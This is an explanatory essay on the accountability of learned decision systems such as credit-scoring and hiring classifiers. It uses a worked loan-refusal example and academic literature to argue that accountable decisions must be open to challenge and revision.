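# Accountability of learned decision systems: why a decision must be open to revision when it is challenged

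## How a learned decision system reaches a decision

A learned decision system makes or recommends decisions about people using a model fitted to data on past cases. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to screen job applicants, child-protection agencies to pick out families for attention, and police forces to help decide what happens to someone after an arrest. Each system has a model, which takes recorded facts about a person and returns a category or a score, and a rule that turns this output into a decision.

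Nobody writes the model's formula by hand, and in many systems nobody looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect. A person who gets a bad result may therefore find it hard to learn why, and even harder to get it changed. Researchers who study accountability examine what the organisations behind such a decision owe that person. Accountability is, roughly, a duty to explain and justify a decision to people who can question it and bring about consequences.

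### From past cases to a score

Most of these models are classifiers, which assign a case to a category, such as "safe" or "risky" for a borrower, or return a score for that category. Building one starts with past cases and their outcomes. A public example is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a table of 1,000 real loans from 1973 to 1975, with one row per loan. Twenty columns hold features, the recorded facts that a model takes as input, including the state of the borrower's checking account, the size and purpose of the loan, savings, time with the current employer, and whether the borrower had a landline telephone. The last column holds the target, the outcome the model has to predict, which here is whether the borrower kept to the credit contract. In this table, 700 borrowers did and 300 did not.

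The compilers of the German table deliberately overrepresented bad loans by a wide margin, so a model fitted to the table without correction would overestimate how risky borrowers were in general. The table also covers only loans that the bank granted, and nobody knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

The next step is training. The designers choose the features, the categories and the general form of the model, but a learning algorithm picks the actual formula, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain for readers without a technical background. The algorithm searches among formulas of the chosen form for one that performs well on the past cases. One of the simplest forms is a weighted sum. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 0.5, adds 0.6 for a certain level of savings, adds 0.8 for long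 employment and subtracts 0.5 for instalment plans with other lenders. (These weights are invented, and a real model would have more of them.) An applicant to whom all of this applies has a total of 1.4, which the standard logistic formula converts into a probability of repaying:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4}} \approx 0.80$$

Training such a model adjusts the weights until the totals tend to be high for loans that borrowers repaid and low for the others. Other models, such as neural networks or large collections of decision trees, combine the features in more complicated ways, which makes it much harder to tell how a given feature affected a given score.

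The weights record correlations. If a model gave a positive weight to having a telephone line in 1974, that would only mean that borrowers with telephones repaid more often in this data, perhaps because they were better off. The telephone did not cause them to repay. A model can predict well from correlations, but a correlation may disappear when circumstances change. Developers therefore test a model on cases that they kept out of the training. According to Scantamburlo and colleagues, good test results justify confidence about future cases only if the test set is large enough, played no part in the training, and comes from the same kind of source as the future cases. A spam filter that did well on emails from 1995 may fail on emails from 2017.

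A deployed credit model usually stays the same until somebody retrains it. In *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a series of meetings between the European Central Bank and 13 banks it supervises, no bank reported letting its models keep learning after deployment.

### From a score to a decision

The applicant with the total of 1.4 has asked her bank for a loan, and the model estimates a 0.80 probability that she will repay it. The bank refuses her because it approves only applicants above about 0.83. That threshold follows if a bad loan costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, which is the ratio in the cost table of the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)*, an older version of the German data.

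Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write this kind of rule compactly. If $x$ stands for an applicant's features, $\hat{p}(x)$ for the estimated probability of repayment and $\tau$ for the threshold, the bank approves when $\hat{p}(x) > \tau$ and refuses otherwise. The bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, which nobody can observe on the day she applies. It doesn't know the true probability of repayment for people with her features either, so it relies on an estimate from a model that could have come out differently. The features used to compute that estimate may also contain mistakes. They come from her application form, the bank's own records of her account, and outside sources such as court judgments, where the bank may have picked up the record of another person with the same name.

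If the model's estimates are sound, about eighty in every hundred applicants with her score of 0.80 would repay, so the score is also not a finding that she will default. The bank refuses all hundred under a policy that may be reasonable but did not come from the model.

This is why it matters to distinguish the prediction from the decision. The two are easy to confuse because many classifiers have the threshold built in and return "risky" instead of a number. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, argue that a prediction affects nobody until a rule or policy attaches a consequence to it, so fairness is a property of the whole system. In lending, the rule depends on factors unrelated to the applicant, such as the interest rate and what else the bank could do with the money. A rival bank that earned more on each repaid loan might accept anyone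 above 0.75, and would then approve her using the same model and the same estimate.

People also judge predictions and decisions by different standards. A lender can check how accurate its predictions were against what borrowers later did. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that there is no such record for decisions, which have to be judged by their purpose and their effects on the people involved. So the applicant could have two different complaints. She might think that 0.80 is too low an estimate for someone in her position, or she might accept the estimate but think that a bank should lend to people who are 80% likely to repay.

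### Automation and recommendation in current use

A fully automated system applies its rule and issues the decision without anyone's involvement. In other systems, the model's output is advice to a professional. One example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which the police in Durham, England, launched in 2017. It consists of 509 decision trees, each casting one vote on whether a person under arrest will commit a serious offence, a lesser offence or none within two years. The forecast with the most votes goes to a custody officer, who decides what to do.

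According to the European Banking Authority's factsheet *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), 92% of EU banks use AI, and credit scoring is among the uses. By their own account, the banks in the ECB workshops mostly use credit models to support human decisions, but sometimes process small retail loans automatically. They did not agree on the human's role. At some banks, the person only explained the decision to customers who asked.

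*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) draws on records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from late 2018 to 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role had played the games from random profiles in its own database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 were labelled "recommend", and those who scored below it "do not recommend". A "recommend" label therefore indicates resemblance to current staff more than it predicts how well an applicant will do the job.

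The employer formally made the final decision, but an average position drew 2,404 applications, far too many for anyone to read. The 41.8% of applications without a recommendation were unlikely to be considered further, so the employer's formal role made little difference to those applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection, which seems right at that volume.

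How a decision is reached also has legal consequences. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, uses the term "automated decision-making" only for decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people (*Recruitment rewired*). Its main finding in 2026 was that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making such decisions, without meaningful human involvement (summarised in SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*).

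Large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are also used in hiring. None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring in 2025, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms. One of them, Talenteria, uses OpenAI's models for tasks that include the initial screening of candidates, though it is unclear how much of the scoring they do. *Humanless Resources*, the group's report on the investigation, describes how it submitted the same CV repeatedly for the same legal post and got match scores between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10. The group then set a threshold of 6, below which the software was supposed to move candidates to a "Reject" folder. The software did this inconsistently, rejecting two candidates with a score of 2.83 but leaving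 others with the same score alone. Talenteria replied that it has since changed its models and scoring logic, and that recruiters can now override the score.

A language model only loosely fits the usual description of a classifier. Its developer trained it on enormous amounts of text, and that training need not involve a table of past applicants or a target like "repaid the loan". It can also give identical CVs different scores, whereas a weighted sum like the one above always gives the same score for the same features. Once the CVs are scored, a threshold sorts them into two piles, as at the bank.

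### The people around a refusal

The loan applicant is the decision-subject, the person about whom the bank makes the decision. The developer, who built the model, and the deployer, the bank that uses it, also have a stake in the decision. They may be two departments of one bank or two separate companies. The banks at the ECB workshops mostly built their own credit models, while the employers in the pymetrics data bought theirs from a vendor.

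The split affects who can answer her questions. Scantamburlo and colleagues observe in their 2023 paper on prediction and decision that developers generally aim for accuracy and often lack the knowledge of context, or the standing, to decide what would be fair. The bank's managers know the interest rates and the business strategy, but they may not know how the model combines savings with employment. She would therefore have to ask the developer why her estimate is 0.80, but only the bank can explain why that isn't enough.

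The loan officer stands between her and both of them. The officer may have met her and may know things about her that the model's features don't record, but may have no explanation of the score and no authority to depart from it. A regulator, such as a banking supervisor or a data protection authority, is more interested in the pattern across thousands of refusals than in hers. Some other applicants had the same score and were also refused, and if the bank makes an exception for her, they can reasonably ask for one too. Others got loans, but a change of threshold or model could lead the bank to refuse similar applicants in future. All of these are stakeholders, meaning people or bodies with a legitimate interest in the decision.

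She chose to go to the bank, and she can try another. Scantamburlo and colleagues, in the 2018 chapter, contrast cases like hers with child safeguarding and welfare, where people have little or no choice about dealing with the authority that scores them. These people cannot turn to a different authority with a lower threshold.

An applicant who has been refused might want to know which choices produced the refusal: what the bank recorded about her, which past loans the model learned from, and why the threshold is 0.83 rather than 0.79. She might also want to object. Perhaps she paid off the instalment plan that lowered her score by 0.5 last year, or perhaps she has just signed a contract for a better job and the model has no feature for that. Objecting is different from seeking advice on how to qualify next time, which researchers call recourse. Freiesleben and colleagues separate the two: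 recourse means accepting the decision as correct and looking for something the applicant can change about her situation, while contesting a decision means saying that it was wrong.

She will also want the refusal changed if she is right. Without the deduction for the instalment plan, her total is 1.9 and her estimated probability of repaying is 0.87, which is above the bank's cutoff, so by its own rule the bank should lend to her. The job contract is harder to account for because the model has no input for it, so somebody at the bank would have to decide how much it should count.

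## What it means to be accountable for a decision

The applicant wants the bank to account for refusing her loan. The word "accountability" is a poor guide to what she can demand, because people use it for many qualities, most of which a bank could have without ever replying to her. Richard Mulgan (2000), in *'Accountability'*, observed that the word had spread well beyond its core sense of being called to account. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, found it used to mean transparency, efficiency, responsiveness and integrity, among other things.

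Bovens, a professor of public administration, proposed a narrower definition for his study of the European Union's institutions, and researchers now apply it to AI as well. Accountability, on his definition, is a relationship between an actor and a forum with three features:

- the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct;
- the forum can question the actor and judge what it did;
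- the actor may face consequences.

The actor and the forum can each be a person or an organisation. Bovens's examples of forums include a minister, a journalist, a court and an audit office. In the loan case, the actor is the bank, and the possible forums are the applicant, an ombudsman, a regulator and a court.

Scholars have disagreed about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, separates being held to account from providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen get people redress without the power to punish anyone.

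The applicant is a weak forum on her own. She can question the bank, but she can do little to penalize it beyond taking her business elsewhere, so she may need the support of an ombudsman or a court. Forums also judge by different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A banking supervisor might check the model's estimates across all borrowers and find nothing wrong, even though one applicant's record is a year out of date.

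### Asking, answering, contesting, revising

Accountability to the applicant has four parts: she can ask about the decision, the bank has to answer, she can contest the decision, and the bank revises it if her objection is good. The last part makes this list stricter than Bovens's definition. We can test the list by removing each part in turn and seeing whether the bank is still accountable to her.

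Suppose the bank sends her a letter giving its main reason, an instalment plan with another lender, but won't take questions. She suspects the bank means the plan she paid off last year, but she can't be sure because the letter leaves out the lender's name and the date of the record. Bovens doesn't count this one-way communication as accountability, however accurate it is. The bank could try to make questions unnecessary by disclosing more, but it would have to guess what each applicant needs to know, and it would still control what the letter included.

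Suppose she can ask anything, but the bank only has to reply that her score was too low. This reply falls short of what Bovens requires, which is both an explanation and a justification. The bank explains the refusal by telling her that her estimate of 0.80 fell short of the 0.83 threshold, and that the instalment plan took 0.5 off her total. It justifies the threshold by giving a reason for it, for example that a bad loan costs five times as much as turning away a good customer. She needs the explanation to find the mistake in her record, and the justification to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

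A bank might show a rejected loan applicant the whole calculation but have no procedure for objections. She would then know exactly what had gone wrong but have no way to get the decision revised.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, the consequences can include a forum blocking or amending the decision, but they don't have to. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of an out-of-date record. When she objects, the bank admits the error and a regulator fines it for poor record-keeping, but the refusal stands. By Bovens's definition the bank has been accountable, because it explained itself, a forum judged it, and it faced consequences. The applicant still has no loan, for a reason that the bank itself admits was false. Requiring that the decision itself be open to revision goes further than Bovens does and needs its own argument, which is roughly that an objection is of little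 use to the person making it if nobody can act on it.

Accountability requires the bank to revise a decision when there are good grounds, not whenever someone complains. If the bank checks and finds that she still owes money on the plan, it can uphold the refusal and still be fully accountable. Some effects of a decision can't be undone. Tsoukiàs (2020), in *Social Responsibility of Algorithms*, even defines a decision as an irreversible allocation of resources. If she wanted the loan for a house that has since gone to another buyer, a new decision won't get her that house, but the bank can still approve the loan or compensate her.

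### Transparency, auditability, responsibility and liability

Accountability requires more than transparency, though people often use the two words as synonyms. If the bank published its model's weights and threshold, it would be transparent, and anyone could work out that a total of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.80. But nobody at the bank would have to discuss her case. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability, since forums need information, but openness doesn't guarantee that a forum will examine what the actor did.

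A system is auditable if somebody can check afterwards what it did and who approved it, which requires good records. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) recommends "reviewability", a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues under which organisations record suitable information throughout the process, starting when they commission a system. An audit need not tell the affected person anything. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing recommender systems, notes that cryptographic methods can prove that someone ran an agreed check on a model and its data without revealing either. An auditor could use such a proof to confirm that the bank had applied its model correctly to every applicant, but the applicant whose record was wrong would still not know that the bank had used it.

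Some computer scientists treat accountability as a property of what a system produces. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which is about matching patients to clinical trials, calls a decision-maker accountable if it returns a decision with a trace of how it was reached, the assumptions that people can override, and the conditions that would reverse the decision. This information would be very useful to someone with a complaint and to the forum that hears it, but the definition doesn't include anyone who is entitled to complain or anyone who has to respond, so those roles would still have to be set up.

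Tsoukiàs, who studies decision support, also starts from the system. He distinguishes several levels of accountability, asking whether people can trace what the algorithms did, explain the results to any stakeholder, give the ultimate reasons for a particular decision, and get the same decision again from the same input. If they can't get the same decision again, perhaps because the system learns each time it runs, he asks what reasons would satisfy the parties to a dispute. The recruitment software that scored one CV anywhere between 5.5 and 7.23 would fail the repeatability test. The bank's weighted sum would pass it, but each rerun would also repeat the refusal, because the outdated instalment plan would still be in the input.

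Responsibility is close to accountability but doesn't need a forum. A loan officer who doubts a refusal and reopens the file acts responsibly, although nobody has called her to account. People also use "responsible" to mean "to blame". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did, from blameworthiness, which comes up only if the answer fails. A justification shows that the conduct wasn't faulty, while an excuse admits the fault but gives a reason not to blame the person. If another lender sent the bank old data, the bank may have a good excuse. That excuse would protect the bank from blame, but it wouldn't be a reason to keep refusing the applicant.

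Liability means having to bear the consequences of a decision, typically in law. Tsoukiàs argues that anyone who automates a decision should settle in advance who will be liable for it, as aviation did long ago by making airlines liable for aircraft that fly on autopilot. In his view, an algorithm's designers and the clients who ordered it can be liable, but the algorithm itself can't. A bank could be liable without being accountable in Bovens's sense, since it could settle a claim and pay compensation without explaining anything.

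*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies Bovens's definition to the AI itself and concludes that in too many cases people can't question today's AI or discuss its actions with it, let alone sanction it. When a bank refuses a loan, it is more useful to ask whether the applicant can question the bank, discuss the decision with it and sanction it.

### Three uses of information about a decision

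What the bank should tell her depends on what she wants to do with the information. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three purposes: justification, recourse and contestability.

Huang and Grote use "justification" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for everyone it will be applied to. The evidence is mostly statistical, such as the model's track record and whether it works equally well for different groups. It also matters whether the target measures the right thing, since health costs, for example, can be a bad measure of health needs. Ordinary applicants can't check most of this, so Huang and Grote put the burden on developers and deployers, and say the public is entitled to assurance that competent people have done the work.

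Recourse concerns the next decision, on the assumption that both sides want to cooperate. For instance, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got them an interview.

People contest a decision after it has been made, and their relationship with the institution that made it is adversarial. The person affected suspects a mistake, while the institution may prefer not to find one because it could lose trust or face legal claims.

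The same piece of information can serve two of these purposes. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had no instalment plan. Someone who still had a plan could take this as advice to pay it off and apply again. The applicant has no plan, so for her it is evidence that the bank has the wrong record. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can calculate her own and see that it already meets that threshold. But the explanation might just as well have been about another feature, so Huang and Grote think it would be simpler for the bank to ask her to check its record of her. Proof that the model is accurate in general wouldn't help either woman, because an accurate model can still give a bad estimate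 from bad data.

### How much evidence a challenge needs

For Huang and Grote, a decision is contestable if the person it concerns receives information that can serve "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". They say "information" rather than "explanation" because some useful facts, such as how uncertain the prediction about her was, don't explain anything. "Revoked" here also covers a review, a correction or a rerun. They write "as a basis" to acknowledge that information alone isn't enough if, for instance, the law gives her no way to use it.

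The information has to be compelling, and Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for that. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the institution should review the decision. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition uses the triggering standard.

The applicant could probably trigger a review with the other lender's final statement, which shows that she paid off the plan. Before overturning the refusal, the bank would have to confirm the payment and recalculate her estimate, which would then rise above the threshold. A second applicant might have the same mistake in his record but a total of only 0.9, which gives an estimate of 0.71. Correcting the record would raise his total to 1.4 and his estimate to 0.80, so the bank would still refuse him. His evidence is as good as hers and he is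 just as entitled to a review, even though the review would not change the outcome.

The model has no feature for the applicant's new job contract. The contract might well justify reviewing the refusal, but nobody can say in advance whether it is enough to overturn it.

A low bar for triggering a review also makes it easier to settle who has to prove what. Huang and Grote observe that the person contesting a decision has to detect the error. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the organisation operating the system should have to prove that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. These positions are compatible if the applicant only has to point to a serious possibility of error and the bank then has to show that its decision was sound. This division seems sensible because she knows when she paid off her debts and the bank knows how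 it calculated her score. If she had to meet the standard for overturning the decision before anyone would look at her file, she would need to prove things that only the bank can check.

### Narrow and broad contestability

Huang and Grote deliberately limit their definition to one unfavourable decision about one layperson, and for simplicity they assume that no human took part in the decision. If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the officer used the score, because the officer might have misused a good estimate or compensated for a bad one.

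*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) uses "contestable" much more broadly, to describe a system that is open to human intervention throughout its life, including while people are still designing it. Outsiders could then dispute the choice of data or the design of the model before it had refused anybody. The paper drew five features of such systems from a literature review, including explanations and a way to request human review, and six practices, including quality assurance and third-party oversight. It also takes up Sarra's earlier point that human involvement isn't enough unless the decision-subject and the person in control can exchange arguments about the particular case.

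Huang and Grote reply that much of this belongs under justification. They want to keep the two apart because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to challenge one decision. That reason is good when the complaint is about a wrong record, but weaker when the applicant accepts her estimate but objects to the threshold. Her complaint then concerns the policy for all applicants, and under the narrow definition she may have no way to raise it.

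The Australian government ran an automated system, now known as "robo-debt", that compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people debt notices. It matched records rather than using a learned model. As Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) recount in *Conceptualising Contestability*, the government pressed people to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove the debt. A tribunal overturned some debts on appeal for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it, for four years in all, and conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action. People who appealed could get their own debts cancelled, but many never appealed.

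In their main study, Lyons and colleagues analysed public responses to an AI ethics framework that the Australian government proposed in 2019, which had contestability as one of its eight principles. The 65 published submissions that mentioned contestability, or related terms such as appeal and redress, did not agree about what it was. Some respondents thought it valuable in itself, and a couple described it as a basic democratic right. Others saw it as a means to something else. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University, for example, argued that accountability entails contestability, and that contestability matters only as far as it contributes to accountability. Most respondents pictured an appeal after the decision, much like an appeal against a human official's decision, and many wanted it to be legally enforceable and to lead to some form of redress. The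 respondents came mainly from universities and business, so the study reveals little about what people subject to such decisions want.

This disagreement could matter in practice. Lyons and colleagues point out that if contestability is only a means to another principle, an organisation might choose a different means. It could provide explanations, declare itself transparent and treat appeals as optional. An applicant could then receive a full explanation and still have no way to object. So even if contesting matters only for the sake of accountability, a bank can't replace it with an explanation.

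### Who has to answer

Several people contributed to the refusal. Someone obtained the record of the instalment plan, the developer chose the features, managers approved the threshold, and a loan officer passed on the result. Outsiders find it hard to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member, or each individual for their own contribution. Holding the organisation to account is easiest for the applicant, because she doesn't have to know how the bank divides its work. But somebody inside the bank still has to find the answer and have the power to change the decision.

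Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, argue that responsibility tends to get lost between the analyst, who designs the algorithm, and the decision-maker, who uses it. The analyst has to fix rules in advance for the general case and can't foresee every situation, while the decision-maker deals with actual cases and knows from experience about exceptions that are hard to put into rules. The two can talk, but some cases and disputes will never come up. Each then assumes that the other is responsible for those cases and disputes, which end up in what Bellenguez and colleagues call an "undefined area".

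*Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (2022), on the ethics of using mathematical models to advise organisations, uses a delivery company as its running example. A manager who plans routes by hand seldom finds the shortest one, which leaves the drivers some slack. An algorithm that minimises distance can remove that slack and wear the drivers out. The manager may never have asked for such a tight schedule, and the analyst may have minimised distance simply because that is the standard way to set up the problem. Clients often don't notice such choices, and the paper considers it unlikely that they realise how much changing the analyst's assumptions could alter the result, even when they have agreed to those assumptions.

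Bellenguez and colleagues think that automation enlarges the undefined area. When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, the analyst can't consult them all and has to settle more in advance. The decision-makers work through an interface that discourages exceptions, and they gradually lose the ability to judge cases for themselves. Tsoukiàs observed in an earlier overview that people rarely contest automated recommendations and usually follow them, so in practice the recommendations work as decisions.

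Bellenguez and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often disputes go unanswered in this way. They conclude by placing much of the responsibility on society as a whole, which helps the applicant less than their diagnosis does. That conclusion makes sense for navigation apps, another of their examples, where millions of separate choices together fill quiet streets with traffic. A loan refusal is different because one organisation chose to use the system and can stop using it. If society as a whole were responsible for the refusal, the applicant would have nobody to appeal to.

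It is more practical to make people answer for what they control. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that people should be answerable in proportion to their influence and control, and that different people may commission a system, maintain its evidence, approve it and act on its output. An executive who approves a system needs to know about the relevant uncertainties and have a real opportunity to change or refuse what the system recommends, but doesn't have to be able to reconstruct every calculation. Without that knowledge and opportunity, the executive's signature shows who gave approval but not the grounds for it.

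At the bank, whoever keeps the records would answer for the instalment plan, the developer for the 0.5 that the plan took off her total, and the managers for the threshold. None of them would have to answer for the job contract, because the developer built the model without a feature for it and the loan officer has no authority to override the score. Unless the bank gives somebody the authority to weigh such evidence, each of them can truthfully tell her that it isn't their decision.

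## Why accountability requires that a decision can be revised

Bovens's definition lets a bank count as accountable if it admits a mistake, pays a fine and leaves the refusal in place. The stricter demand, that the bank must also be able to change the decision, rests on four premises:

1. Whoever exercises power over people owes them reasons that they can assess.
2. A decision rests on choices that could have gone otherwise, and on incomplete information.
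3. The people affected often hold the missing facts or objections.
4. A right to object that can never change anything does not hold anyone to account.

If all four premises are true, a decider who is accountable to the people affected must be able to change a decision when they object with good reason. The premises apply to a human loan officer as much as to a classifier. Whether a classifier can meet the requirement is a separate question.

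### A precedent in health care

Health insurers and public health services have to decide which treatments they won't pay for. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed a framework for such decisions in American managed care and called it "accountability for reasonableness". *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, a critique of Daniels's theory, explains that he turned to fair procedure because principles of justice are too coarse to settle these cases. A committee that accepts that health care should protect people's opportunities still has to decide how far to favour the sickest patients when the same money would do more total good elsewhere.

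*Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* lists the framework's four conditions as relevance, publicity, appeals and enforcement. The institution must base its decisions on reasons that fair-minded people can agree are relevant, and it must publish both the decisions and the reasons. It must give people opportunities to have decisions revised in light of new information, and it must have some way of resolving disputes. There must also be a mechanism to ensure that the first three conditions are met.

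An appeal can help people other than the person who makes it. According to *Inequitable access to healthcare in Africa*, appeals give people due process against decisions that harm them, let those affected help improve decisions, and teach the public why a health service needs limits. If a patient points out that a committee overlooked a trial of the drug it refused her, the next patient benefits too.

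### Reasons owed by those with power

Banks are private, and nobody is legally obliged to borrow from them, so we need an argument that they have the kind of power that creates a duty to give reasons. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this duty on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and she includes private ones if they distribute goods that people can hardly do without. Credit can be such a good, even for someone who is free to try another bank.

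One of her examples is IMPACT, a teacher evaluation model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 and used to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had been dismissed. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

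A duty to give reasons doesn't settle which reasons are acceptable. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that defends refusing a loan by citing the past success of its machine learning techniques, the scientific rigour of its tests or divine providence. The applicant might reject any of these. If the bank's own standards decide the matter, accountability is a formality, but if the applicant's do, she can veto even the most accurate and careful system. Binns's answer is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that those who impose rules on others must justify them on grounds that all reasonable people can share, whatever their religion or wider beliefs. The bank therefore can't appeal to providence, even if the appeal is true. Binns accepts that the line between shared and controversial beliefs is hard to draw. Still, both sides can clearly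 examine a claim about how much the bank loses on a bad loan.

Some critics object that nobody holds human decision-makers to this standard. Huang and Grote describe critics who think that a right to explanation demands more transparency than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good science. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, classes both human beings and neural networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. We explain a judge's lenient sentence by saying that she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough to assess an automated decision too, as long as it tracks how the system behaves.

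This objection works against anyone who demands a complete account of how a decision was produced. But the premise asks only for reasons like those a judge states, which a higher court can find bad, and then change the sentence, without knowing how her brain produced them. If loan officers are held to a lower standard, that is a reason to ask more of them. Vredenburgh applies her argument to opaque bureaucracies as well as to algorithms. The two still differ in practice, because people can plead their case to an official in person and automation takes that opportunity away, as Pamuk points out in *Beyond Transparency*. As Lyons and colleagues note, little is known about whether the procedures for contesting human decisions suit algorithmic ones, so the same standard may require different procedures.

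Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that people owe explanations for results, not for the processes that produce them. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Similarly, he sees no need for a bank to explain why its fraud-detection software blocked a card, since the customer can confirm that she made the payment. But the bank can do without an explanation there because the customer, who knows the truth, can reverse the decision at once, so the example supports revision.

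Robbins counts loan refusals like our applicant's among the decisions that need an explanation, and concludes that opaque machine learning shouldn't make them. But he thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system. An applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her often can't tell whether a ratio of that size justifies a refusal, though she can tell whether the figure is hers. Vredenburgh's solution is to provide free experts and advocates. Caseworkers used to provide this kind of help in welfare offices. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility process, people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which form or signature was missing.

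### Choices and gaps behind a decision

Anyone who deploys a model takes a position on disputed questions, often without stating it. Binns's examples include whether a prediction based on correlations is good enough to act on, and whether it is fair to treat one person according to how other people behaved. The bank's five-to-one cost ratio was also a choice. At four to one, the threshold would have been 0.80 instead of 0.83, and the applicant, whose estimate was 0.802 before rounding, would have got her loan.

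People outside the organisation seldom hear about such choices. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a chapter on algorithms in the professions, observes that computer scientists usually take transparency to mean openness about a model's internals or outputs. Statisticians and social scientists also expect to learn how the data was gathered and cleaned and how the thresholds were chosen.

Perhaps none of this matters if the choices were good and the system works. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that we can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Understanding a system can also reduce trust in it. People would trust a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs less once they understood that it marked patients down for driving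 a red sports car. An earlier paper, *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023), criticised software that generates explanations after the fact for often failing to identify the actual reasons for a decision. The later paper requires that good reasons support the decision, whatever went on inside the model.

Most of this is compatible with the first two premises, since a justification also consists of reasons that people can assess. But a justified system can still get a particular case wrong. Trials show that paracetamol is safe for most people, yet a patient who develops a rash should stop taking it, and her doctor could not justify continuing it by citing the trials. Babic and colleagues also compare their view to an appeal court, where judges check for errors and unsound reasons without trying to work out the trial judge's true motives. The comparison supports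 the case for revision, because an appeal court that finds a serious error can reverse the decision or send it back for retrial.

### What the people affected know

Australia's robo-debt system spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked only in the summer appeared to have earned money all winter while claiming benefits. Vredenburgh recounts that people could correct such mistakes once campaigners had publicised the general method. They didn't need a detailed account of their own case, because they already knew which weeks they had worked and had only to learn that the government assumed they earned the same amount all year.

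Professionals who work with a model can also know facts that the model lacks. *Shaping Our Tools* suggests that because some algorithms can't explain their logic to people, people may have to pass their knowledge to the machine instead. At the bank, for example, the loan officer might have seen the applicant's new job contract.

However, people who hold a relevant fact don't always know that it is relevant. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, but since the diagnosis he had received no negative feedback about his behaviour at work. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that enforces employment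 discrimination law. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have complained without a lawyer for a father. Behm knew his medical and work history, but he couldn't use it to object without knowing why the employers thought the test mattered. The duty to give reasons therefore has to come before the right to object.

People who hold facts can also have a motive to invent them. Binns mentions online lenders that look at how quickly applicants scroll through the website and whether they use capital letters correctly. If a lender told applicants this, they would capitalise more carefully, and capitalisation would probably stop predicting anything. Vredenburgh's response to gaming is to tell people what actually causes good outcomes, such as repaying a loan, so that those who follow the advice become better borrowers. That deals with people who change their behaviour before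 applying again. In a challenge to a past decision, an applicant who truthfully reports that she has paid off a debt isn't gaming anything. The danger is false evidence, which the bank can check. If our applicant sends in the other lender's final statement, the bank can ask that lender whether it is genuine.

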